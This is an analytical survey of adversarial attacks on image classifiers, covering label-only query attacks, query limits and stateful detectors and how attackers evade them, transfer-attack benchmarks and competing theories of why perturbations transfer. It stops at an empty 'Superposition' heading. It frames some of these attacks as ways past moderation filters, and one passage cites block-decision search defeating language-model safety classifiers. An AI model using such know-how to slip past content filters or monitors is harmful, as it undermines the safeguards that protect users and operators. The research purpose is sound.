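Attacks on image networks don't guarantee the smallest possible change and look for one that is small enough. The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*) starts with an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise. It takes small random steps towards the original image and keeps those that the network still gets wrong. Against ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, it used about 1.2 million predictions per image, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool, which computes gradients from the weights, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. The final perturbations were similar in size, so working without gradients mainly increased the number of queries. The Boundary Attack needed far fewer than 1.2 million queries to reach a change that people could barely see.

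Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the count by using the rejected steps as well. Their attack alternates between halving along a line to reach the boundary and averaging random changes to estimate its direction. They measured the median L2 distance from the original after a fixed number of queries, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images that the networks had classified correctly. The results for untargeted attacks on ResNet networks were:

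| Images | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, a distance of 9.75 means each pixel value typically changes by about 6 of the 255 brightness steps, and 0.84 means about half a step. Targeted attacks were much slower, and their median distance on ImageNet was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries. The untargeted figures may overstate how well the attack would work against a moderation filter, because an ImageNet attacker can cross into any of 999 wrong classes, while a filter has only one boundary to cross.

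Laboratory query counts may also understate how hard it is to attack a commercial service. Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two of Clarifai's image-recognition models, one for brands and one for celebrities. A few perturbations were as small as those for ImageNet networks, but most had a mean squared size thousands of times larger, and some left slightly visible noise.

Newer papers have partly changed how they count queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) counts the queries that a detector flags separately from the rest. It found that earlier attacks designed to avoid flags could send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, a difference that a single total would not show.

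### A result fitted to one target

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) divides label-only attacks into those that use a source model and those that rely only on the target's answers. The second kind works even if the target resembles no other model, because the target's own boundary guides every step.

An image fitted this closely to one model's boundary may not fool another model. The search keeps shrinking the perturbation until the image lies just across the target's boundary, and another model's boundary may be in a different place. Szegedy and colleagues' results on digits suggest that this matters, since their smallest perturbations mostly failed on a second network and somewhat larger ones did much better. Brendel and colleagues did not test whether their images fooled other networks, so their success rates don't measure transfer. Chen and colleagues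 describe the Biased Boundary Attack, which combines queries to the target with a source model's gradient. The gradient helps it choose better steps, which saves queries if the two models are alike.

### Query limits, delays and coarser answers

The simplest defence is to limit how many queries each account can make. Chen and colleagues cite Google's image-recognition service, which allowed 1,800 requests a minute when they wrote. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take about 11 hours, 25,000 take 14 minutes, and 1,000 take 33 seconds. A limit of 100 queries a day would make 25,000 queries take 250 days, but an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in two and a half. The limit would also inconvenience heavy users.

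Delaying answers slows an attack most when each query depends on the previous answer. In HopSkipJump, 25,000 queries cover about 50 rounds, and on a CIFAR-10 image each round includes a line search of about 18 halvings. If every answer took an hour, those halvings alone would take 900 hours, or more than five weeks. Delay slows the random changes less, because the attacker can submit a whole batch at once. An email filter can take a few minutes to decide, but chatbot users expect immediate answers, so delay is practical only for some services or for accounts already under suspicion.

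Hiding scores makes the attacker do more work but does not move the decision boundary. Brendel and colleagues showed this with two networks trained by defensive distillation, a method that makes gradients nearly vanish. The fast gradient sign method failed on both networks. The Boundary Attack, which saw only labels, still succeeded, though the typical change per pixel was larger than on the ordinary networks, by about 8% for MNIST and about 50% for CIFAR-10. A service can hardly make its answers coarser than "allowed" or "blocked", because users need to know whether their message or picture got through.

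### Detecting related queries

A label-only search leaves a trail of near-identical inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting this process instead of trying to recognise the finished adversarial example. Such detectors are called stateful because they keep a record of earlier queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes three designs:

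- The 2019 detector converts each query into a compact representation and compares it with earlier queries from the same account.
- Blacklight computes a set of short codes, or fingerprints, from each query and looks for matches.
- Boundary detection flags accounts that submit many inputs close to the decision boundary.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* notes that the first two designs can mistake innocent but similar queries, such as successive stills from a security camera, for an attack. Boundary detection avoids this problem but may react late, since an attacker who can place queries near the boundary is probably close to succeeding. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors. Designers usually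 pick the similarity threshold by hand, and a looser one catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

Later tests found that attackers can evade these detectors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* cites label-only attacks that get past Blacklight, and *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. A high detection rate against attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector is therefore weak evidence that it will catch an attacker who knows about it. These detectors can still make an attack take more queries, because queries that look unrelated also tend to reveal less about the boundary around a particular image.

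### Counting blocked queries

An operator can also count how often the filter blocks each account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that attacks shouldn't be judged by their total number of queries, because a flagged query can lead to throttling or suspension. Existing label-only attacks trigger many flags. The Boundary Attack, for instance, adjusts its sideways steps so that about half of them still evade the filter, which would block the other half.

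The line search shows why flags are hard to avoid. Halving finds the right one of 1,024 intervals in 10 queries, and the filter flags about 5 of them on average. An attacker who starts from the allowed end and moves one interval at a time triggers only one flag, but may need over a thousand queries. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the new attacks needed only moderately more queries in total, while others needed far more.

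*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) notes that even the few hundred flagged queries that remain are more than enough to alert a defender, who can then limit the account's rate, block it or have a person review it. That depends on someone connecting the flags, which an attacker may spread over many accounts. An operator who suspends accounts too readily will also lose legitimate users whose content often falls near the threshold. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, that automated search using only block decisions had defeated deployed language-model classifiers. The search triggered many flags, and they called for monitoring across interactions.

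This kind of monitoring cannot detect an attacker who prepares an input on another model and submits it once. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* therefore paired its detector with separate defences against transfer, and claimed only that the combination might make a classifier robust to attackers without access to its weights.

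## How often perturbations transfer between image classifiers

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues studied attacks prepared on a source model. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) puts the transfer success rate in earlier studies at around 30–70%. In newer experiments on image classifiers, rates range from under 10% to over 90%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the attacks and models, but some comes from how researchers count successes.

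### What the rate is a share of

Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images, all of which the source model first classified correctly. The target model gets 200 of the originals wrong. After the perturbation, the source model gets 300 images wrong and the target model gets 360 wrong, namely the same 200 and 160 new ones. The 300 images that fool the source model include 60 that the target model already had wrong and 120 of its new errors. This one experiment gives four different rates:

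| Images counted | Number | Target model wrong | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All perturbed images | 1,000 | 360 | 36% |
| Those the target model first classified correctly | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Those that fooled the source model | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Those that fooled the source model and that the target model first classified correctly | 240 | 120 | 50% |

The first and third rates count the target model's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. The last rate comes closest to an attacker's real chances, because an attacker can test each image on the source model and discard the failures. However, it doesn't show how often the attack fails on the source model, which here is 70% of the time.

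*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports two of these measures for image networks: the transfer rate among perturbations that fooled the source model, and the target model's error on all perturbed images. Both followed the same pattern across models, so the choice of denominator may matter less for ranking models than for judging the size of the threat.

Studies also differ in what they count as fooling the target model. Katzir and Elovici count any change in its answer, whereas the benchmark described next counts any incorrect answer.

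### A benchmark with one usual source model

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. Each attack was run on 1,000 ImageNet-type images and could change every pixel value by up to 16/255, or 16 brightness steps. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by that much gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 24. HopSkipJump's perturbations on ImageNet had a median L2 norm of 0.84 after 20,000 label-only queries, so transfer attacks save queries but may use far larger perturbations.

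Wang and colleagues usually used ResNet-50 as the source model. They tested the perturbed images on eight standard classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, and against five defences. Four of the classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). The other four are vision transformers, which split the image into patches and compute how the patches relate (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The success rate is the share of all perturbed images that the target model labels incorrectly, as in the first row of the table above.

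Here are the rates for six untargeted attacks, in per cent. "AT" is a model with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on adversarial examples. "HGD" is a denoiser meant to remove the perturbation before classification.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | AT | HGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 | 8.8 |
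| Basic iterative (I-FGSM) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 5.9 |
| With momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 17.9 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 70.9 | 49.7 | 73.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 86.7 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 98.1 |

The basic iterative attack repeats the fast gradient sign method in ten small steps. It fools ResNet-50 on almost every image, but ViT misclassifies only 7.5% of the resulting images. The single-step attack fools ResNet-50 on just under half of the images but does better than the iterative attack on every other model in the table. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the iterative attack overfitting the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50.

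Stronger attacks reduce the overfitting. Momentum combines the current gradient with those of earlier steps, GRA averages gradients at several points near the image, and MEF searches for perturbations that keep working when the image changes slightly. OPS, which applies random transformations and perturbations while computing the gradient, raises ViT's error to 90.6% with the same source model and pixel limit. The 7.5% error is therefore mostly due to a weak attack and is a poor measure of how well ViT resists transfer. Many of the stronger attacks need more computation because they process several copies of the image at each step.

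The benchmark's averages overstate how well every attack transfers because they include the source model, ResNet-50. The basic iterative attack averages 27.7% over all 13 classifiers but 21.7% without ResNet-50. Claims of progress between papers are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that several newer gradient attacks do worse than the older VMI-FGSM, which averages 52.7%. For example, AI-FGTM averages 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM averages 39.9%.

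Models with the same name can differ in robustness. The torchvision library now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and these are more robust than the older weights. Researchers may also overstate how often attacks succeed by testing perturbed images with unrounded pixel values, since a real attacker would usually have to submit an image file, which rounds them. Wang and colleagues recommend saving images in a standard format before testing them.

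### Ordinary errors in the figures for defences

The adversarially trained model misclassifies about 40% of images under each of the three weakest attacks in the table. The benchmark doesn't report how often the model misclassifies unperturbed images, so the 40% may overstate how often perturbations transfer to it.

For this model, the benchmark cites *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which used a fast form of adversarial training to produce two ImageNet classifiers. One was trained against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel and misclassified 39.1% of unperturbed images. The other was trained against changes of up to 4/255 and misclassified 44.55%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) misclassified 39.4%. Nearly all of the constant 40% is therefore probably the model's ordinary error on unperturbed images.

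This can't be exact, because Wang and colleagues don't say which version they used, and their 1,000 images are not the ones used to measure the published accuracy. In a random sample of 1,000, chance could move an error rate of 39% by about three percentage points either way. The 2/255 version fits better, since most of the attacks scored below 44.55%.

If s is the error on perturbed images and e is the ordinary error, the share of initially correct images that an attack spoils is roughly

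(s − e) / (1 − e).

This assumes that images the model misclassified before the attack stay misclassified. With e at 39.1%, the basic iterative attack makes the model misclassify about 1% of the images it initially classified correctly, compared with 14% for MEF and 36% for OPS. DRA, an attack that first fine-tunes the source model, raises the error to 70.8%, which means that about 52% of the initially correct images are now misclassified. In this benchmark, adversarial training therefore blocks the weak attacks almost completely, but not the strongest ones.

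The same caution applies to the low figures for standard models. ViT must misclassify some unperturbed images, so the basic iterative attack fooled it on fewer than 7.5% of images. Randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, also seems to have a baseline error rate. Its error was 26.2% under the basic iterative attack and 27.4% with momentum.

NRP, a defence that tries to clean the image, had an error rate of 42.3% under the basic iterative attack, which is weak, and 15.3% under DSVA, another attack. Unless DSVA's perturbations corrected many mistakes, NRP's error rate on unperturbed images is no higher than about 15%, so ordinary error can't account for most of the 42.3%.

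HGD's error depends almost entirely on the attack. It is 5.9% under the basic iterative attack, 73.6% under GRA and 86.7% under MEF. Across the benchmark's untargeted attacks, it ranges from 1.4% to 98.1%. A study that used only the basic iterative attack could have presented HGD as a nearly complete defence.

A ranking of attacks on standard models may not hold for defended ones. The TIM attack averages gradients over shifted copies of the image, while the DIM attack resizes and pads the image. TIM does worse than DIM on all seven standard models other than the source, but against DiffPure, a defense that uses a diffusion model to clean images, TIM scores 32.3% and DIM 19.9%.

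### Why averaging helps

Suppose the source model's gradient at an image is the sum of a part s that the target model shares and a part e that is peculiar to the source model. A step along this gradient moves the target model's score through s, while the movement along e is wasted. Now suppose the attacker averages the gradients of K source models whose peculiar parts are unrelated and equally long. The average is

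s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K)/K.

The shared part keeps its full length, while the peculiar part shrinks by a factor of √K. If each peculiar part is r times as long as s, the cosine of the angle between the average and s is

1 / √(1 + r²/K).

With r = 3, this is 0.32 for one source model, 0.55 for four and 0.80 for sixteen. A step of the same length therefore moves the target model's score about 1.75 times as far with four source models as with one.

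An attacker can apply the same idea to a single model by resizing or shifting the image, computing a gradient for each version and averaging the gradients. This tends to cancel the parts of the gradient that depend on exact pixel positions and keep the parts related to the object in the picture. It also keeps any peculiarities of the source model that appear in every version, because all the gradients come from the same network. An ensemble of similar models has the same limitation because their peculiarities are related.

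Wang and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues (2017) with the first ensemble attack, which averaged the probabilities that several models predicted. The benchmark includes an attack of this kind that uses all four convolutional networks as source models:

| Target model | Momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone | Basic ensemble of four convolutional networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 14.5 | 32.2 |
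| PiT | 22.5 | 52.6 |
| Visformer | 26.2 | 67.5 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 65.3 |
| AT | 40.6 | 43.4 |
| HGD | 17.9 | 63.0 |

The average over the four transformers and five defences, none of which was a source model, rises from 27.7% to 52.2%. The benchmark's average for the ensemble is higher, at 66.8%, because it includes the four source models.

Transfer can also improve without a larger ensemble. MEF, using ResNet-50 alone, beats the basic ensemble on every transformer. It fools ViT on 68.4% of images, against 53.7% for MBA, the best ensemble attack in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues did not test combinations of methods from different categories, so these figures don't show how well an ensemble version of MEF would do.

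Perturbations made on a convolutional network generally transfer better to other convolutional networks than to transformers. The basic iterative attack causes an average error of 29.3% on the other three convolutional networks and 12.3% on the four transformers. The relative gap is smaller for the MEF attack, which averages 93.6% on the convolutional networks and about 82% on the transformers.

The pattern is less clear for attacks run on transformers. TGR, an attack designed for transformers, scores 80.3% on VGG-16 when run on ViT, but only 61.3% to 75.1% on the other transformers. Another attack run on ViT scores 87.0% on VGG-16 and only 8.4% on Swin. Architecture type alone is therefore a poor predictor of transfer, and some targets, such as VGG-16, seem easy to fool with attacks run on almost any source model.

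### Targeted attacks

According to Katzir and Elovici, Liu and colleagues also found that transfer rates differ between targeted and untargeted attacks. A competition entry described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) showed a similar difference. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, its untargeted attack fooled many undefended public networks on close to 90% of images or more, but its targeted attack did not transfer well. When the team varied the images during a targeted attack, the classifiers typically gave a wrong label other than the target.

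The 2026 benchmark allows a comparison using the same methods. Targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and untargeted ones for 10, so the targeted attacks had more computation and still did worse:

| Method, with ResNet-50 as the source model | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STM | 90.2 | 14.9 | 56.7 | 3.4 |
| DeCoWA | 98.7 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 7.2 |
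| BSR | 96.8 | 27.2 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| L2T | 95.1 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 41.5 |

All four methods vary the input image. L2T, which learns which combination of variations works best, is by far the strongest of them in targeted attacks. It averages 56.6% over all 13 classifiers, well above the 41.3% for Everywhere, an attack designed for the targeted setting. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the best of this group in their text, but their table contradicts this.

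An attack can succeed on almost every image against its source models and still not transfer. In the targeted tests, the basic ensemble attack made ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 output the chosen label for about 99% of images or more, but it did so for less than 1% of images on every transformer.

The targeted OPS row contains an anomaly. It lists success rates of 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, 36.3% on randomised smoothing and 39.1% on DiffPure, but only 19.7% on undefended VGG-16. If these numbers were right, the defences would make the targeted attack easier. No other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeds 0.3% on the adversarially trained model, 0.4% on randomised smoothing or 2.9% on DiffPure.

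The anomaly may arise because the cells for the defences count every misclassification. An adversarially trained model with an ordinary error of about 39% would then score around 45% under an attack that had little effect on it. The benchmark's published formula does count every misclassification, but most of the targeted figures must count only the chosen label, because otherwise the adversarially trained model could not score close to zero. Wang and colleagues do not mention the anomaly, and their conclusion that all targeted attacks have limited effect on defences contradicts the OPS row. Until someone repeats the test, those cells are not good evidence that targeted attacks can defeat the defences.

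Untargeted transfer rates on ImageNet may overstate success against a moderation filter, because mistaking one dog breed for another counts as a success. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) separately counts transferred examples that stay within the same broad group of classes. Targeted rates may understate success against a filter, because a targeted attack has to reach one specific class out of 1,000, while "allowed" probably covers most images a filter receives.

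### Can an attacker predict that a particular example will transfer?

An average transfer rate of 50% could mean that every perturbed image fools half of all possible target models, or that half of the images fool every model and the rest fool none. In the second case, an attacker who can identify the images that transfer can expect to succeed every time.

Katzir and Elovici tested whether attackers can make such predictions. They trained a source model and 100 target models with the same architecture, training data and algorithm, so that only the random initial weights differed. They then made 100 perturbations of each test image on the source model and recorded how many of the target models each one fooled. They did this with a convolutional network on MNIST digits and with VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 photographs:

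| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mean share of target models fooled | 8% | 36% |
| Mean share giving the same wrong label as the source model | 2% | 23% |
| Standard deviation of the share fooled, among perturbations of one image (average) | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation of the share fooled, among all perturbations | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Katzir and Elovici then trained a second source model on CIFAR-10 and repeated the attack with the same settings. The outcomes for the two source models agreed 80% of the time. Much of this agreement came from perturbations that fooled no target model, and when they excluded those, agreement fell to 27%. They conclude that predicting whether a given example will fool a given target model is practically impossible without knowing the target's weights.

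The paper's own figures suggest that transfer is partly predictable. On MNIST, transfer rates were very similar for different perturbations of the same image but varied much more between images. An attacker with the same training data could train several models, test perturbations on them, and learn which images transfer best. Success on MNIST would still be uncertain, because very few images had an average transfer rate of 80% or more.

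The CIFAR-10 figures suggest even more predictability. With a mean of 36%, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.48, and it reaches that value only if each perturbation fools either all the target models or none. The reported 0.45 would mean that most perturbations came close to one of these extremes. This is hard to reconcile with Katzir and Elovici's statement that perfect transfer was extremely rare, so the 0.45 may not measure quite what its description implies.

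The choice of attack also limits the conclusion. Katzir and Elovici used a version of HopSkipJump, which leaves images only just across the source model's boundary, so they fail easily on other models. The benchmark's attacks may use the whole pixel limit to push an image well past that boundary, and several are designed to find perturbations that keep working under small changes. Katzir and Elovici's experiments therefore don't show whether transfer would be just as hard to predict for examples further past the boundary.

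Predicting which adversarial examples will transfer becomes harder when the attacker knows less about the target model. In their last experiment, Katzir and Elovici kept the convolutional source model for MNIST but replaced the target networks with 100 random forests, each of which combines the votes of many decision trees. The average transfer rate rose from 8% on the networks to 74% on the forests, but the correlation between an example's success on the two kinds of target was only 0.24. Without a comparison with random noise of the same size, it is unclear how much of the 74% is due to the attack, since any change of that size might cause the forests to misclassify an image.

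Katzir and Elovici argue that transfer is too unpredictable to be useful to attackers who cannot risk failure. For example, a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system would not accept a 20% chance of detection. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) also argues that claims about transfer often overstate the practical threat, and recommends tests that account for the consequences of failed attempts.

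The argument is weaker when failed attempts matter little to the attacker. Someone uploading thousands of prohibited pictures from disposable accounts cares about how many get through, and the average success rate is a good estimate of that. For repeated attempts with one picture, the average rate alone is not enough to calculate the chance that at least one succeeds. At a success rate of 36%, five independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success, but perturbations of the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chance is lower.

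## Competing explanations of why perturbations transfer

Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, have weight vectors of length 1 that meet at an angle of 60 degrees. Both give an input a score of 2 and block it, so the input is a distance of 2 from each classifier's boundary, where the score is zero. An attacker who knows only A's weights takes the shortest route to A's boundary, a change of length 2 directly against A's weight vector. This lowers B's score by only 2 × cos 60° = 1, so B still blocks the input. The attacker has to double the change to length 4, in the same direction, before B's score also reaches zero.

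Transfer from A to B therefore depends on alignment, meaning how closely the two weight vectors point the same way, and on overshoot, meaning how far the attacker goes past A's boundary. Better alignment reduces the overshoot needed:

| Angle between the weight vectors | Cosine | Length along A's direction that reaches both boundaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1 | 2 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2.3 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 4 |
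| 80° | 0.17 | 11.5 |
| 90° | 0 | no length is enough |

When the two weight vectors are 60 degrees apart, a change of only 2.3 along the direction halfway between them would also reach both boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem concerns shared perturbations of this kind, and an attacker needs some knowledge of B to find this one.

In an image with 3,072 values, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.02 in absolute value. If two models relied on unrelated directions, a change along one model's direction would need a length of more than 100 to cross both models' boundaries, even with the right sign. So when small perturbations transfer, the models must have similar directions, and the main disagreement is about why they do.

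### Gaps between real boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far past one image network's decision boundary a perturbation must go to fool another network. They moved MNIST digits in the direction of an adversarial example made on a source network and recorded the distance at which each network's answer changed. The source network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the distance to the target network's boundary differed by an average of 0.32, or 0.63 when the target had adversarial training. The attack moved images by 5, well over the 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 needed on average, so it still tended to work on the defended network.

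The same study compared two ways of making perturbations. Those made with a single gradient step transferred 95% of the time, while those from an attack confined to the region where the source network is exactly linear transferred only 17% of the time. Both rates count only perturbations that fooled the source network, on images that both networks classified correctly before they were perturbed. The confined attack can find smaller perturbations, so its rate may be low because they don't go far past the source network's decision boundary. They may also have pointed in directions that fewer networks share.

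Overshoot also gives an attacker more directions to choose from. Suppose the margin is m and the attacker makes several perturbations of length ε at right angles to one another. Each one crosses a flat boundary only if its component along the gradient is at least a fraction m/ε of its length. The squares of these fractions cannot add up to more than 1, so at most (ε/m)² of the perturbations can work. This allows up to 4 directions when ε is twice the margin and up to 25 when it is five times the margin.

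Using this result, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such perturbations per image on a fully connected network, 25 of which also fooled a second one. Random combinations of these perturbations, with length 5, fooled the source network 99% of the time and the target network 89% of the time. The shared region was much smaller for a pair of convolutional networks, where only about 2 of 15 perturbations transferred.

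Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, added the target model's sensitivity and the source model's complexity. If an attacker takes a step of length ε along the source model's gradient, the target model's loss rises by roughly

ε × (length of the target model's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients).

A sensitive target has a large gradient, so even a poorly aligned step can fool it. In the opening example, B would need no overshoot if its margin were 1. The source model's complexity matters because a complex model's gradient can change direction within a short distance and reflect local irregularities that no other model shares. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularised source models tended to produce more transferable perturbations, and that complex target models tended to be easier to fool.

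This formula can predict transfer from measurable quantities, but it does not explain the alignment. It would hold whether the models shared useful knowledge or the same accident of training.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the alignment to patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that

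E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition.

For example, suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 pixels equals 0.01 × y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each pixel is only weakly correlated with the label, and a person would not notice the pattern. But the sum of the pixels divided by 100 has an average of y and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label 84% of the time. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02 toward the other class, which a person would not notice either, the average becomes −y and the sign is wrong 84% of the time.

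The explanation of transfer has three premises:

1. Ordinary image collections contain useful non-robust features.
2. Standard training rewards a feature only for agreeing with the label, so networks learn to use non-robust features along with the rest.
3. Networks trained on data from the same source tend to learn similar non-robust features.

A perturbation that reverses such a feature for one network will then often reverse it for another.

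Ilyas and colleagues tested the first two premises by building a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a frog, then labelled the result "frog". After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. They picked each new label at random in one version and used a fixed rule in another, such as labelling every dog "frog".

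| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the stricter test. With random labels, a perturbation towards "frog" may slightly strengthen some visible, robust frog feature, and the new network could learn from that because nothing else visible is related to the labels. With the fixed rule, the visible features are paired with the wrong labels, so a network that learned to call dog shapes "frog" would misclassify every dog in the test. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mostly from features in the perturbations that also help classify ordinary pictures.

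Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, proposed that the new network was in effect reconstructing the old one from examples of its answers, a process known as distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't simply have recovered the old network's weights. It might have learned the old network's features, but that is what Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues were claiming, and those features would not help on ordinary pictures if they were only defects of the old network.

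In a complementary experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. The architecture and training method were standard, so a network's fragility depends at least partly on its training data.

Transfer depends on the third premise, but the evidence for it is thinner. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule data made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these data were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the explanation, but five architectures are a small sample, and some other similarity to ResNet-50 could have produced both results.

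### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that exploit the peculiarities of a single network. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more that differed only in their random starting weights. His attack minimised

(loss of the attacked network on the chosen wrong label) + (average loss of the other ten on the correct label),

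so it looked for images that fooled the attacked network but not the other ten. He then tried the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 and counted a success only if it gave the same wrong label.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, each pixel value changed by up to 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Standard, L2 norm up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
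| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The attacked network was thus almost equally vulnerable to perturbations that transfer and to those that do not. The attack did not use the new network, so the ten networks must have shared most of what makes standard perturbations transfer to the new one.

When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his own perturbations, the new network classified only 2.5% to 2.8% of ordinary test pictures correctly. In 71% to 76% of cases it gave the label that the rule assigned to the visible object, so it had learned to match visible objects to the wrong labels, as a person would. These perturbations evidently contained almost nothing useful for classifying ordinary pictures.

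Nakkiran also constructed a task without any natural weak direction. Every image is all black or all white except for a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the vulnerability came from overfitting.

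Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing defects such as overfitting therefore will not eliminate the problem. They also argued that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between features and transfer, because a new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that failed to transfer. This second argument is persuasive for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show why the networks share the features, since Nakkiran's networks had both the same architecture and the same data.

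Engstrom and colleagues have a weaker reply to another objection. Nakkiran suggested that standard attacks mix a useful component with a random one. They responded that networks trained on their fixed-rule data learn the hidden pattern better than the visible one. In Nakkiran's replication with standard perturbations, this held under the L2 limit. The new network gave the correct label for 33.2% of ordinary test pictures and the label that the training rule paired with the visible object for 27.3%. Under the per-pixel limit the order reversed, at 23.7% and 40.4%. The preference for hidden patterns therefore depends on how the attacker makes the perturbation.

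The definition of a non-robust feature is also too broad. Gabriel Goh gives the example of adding a useless, fragile quantity to a robust feature such as an animal's shape. The sum meets the definition because the shape makes it useful and the added quantity makes it non-robust. Nakkiran concludes that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition, so the definition is empty. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their theory allows such mixtures but point out that mixtures can't explain the experiment, because an attack would reverse only the useless part. A network trained on the relabelled images would then learn to connect the shape with the wrong label.

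### Superposition

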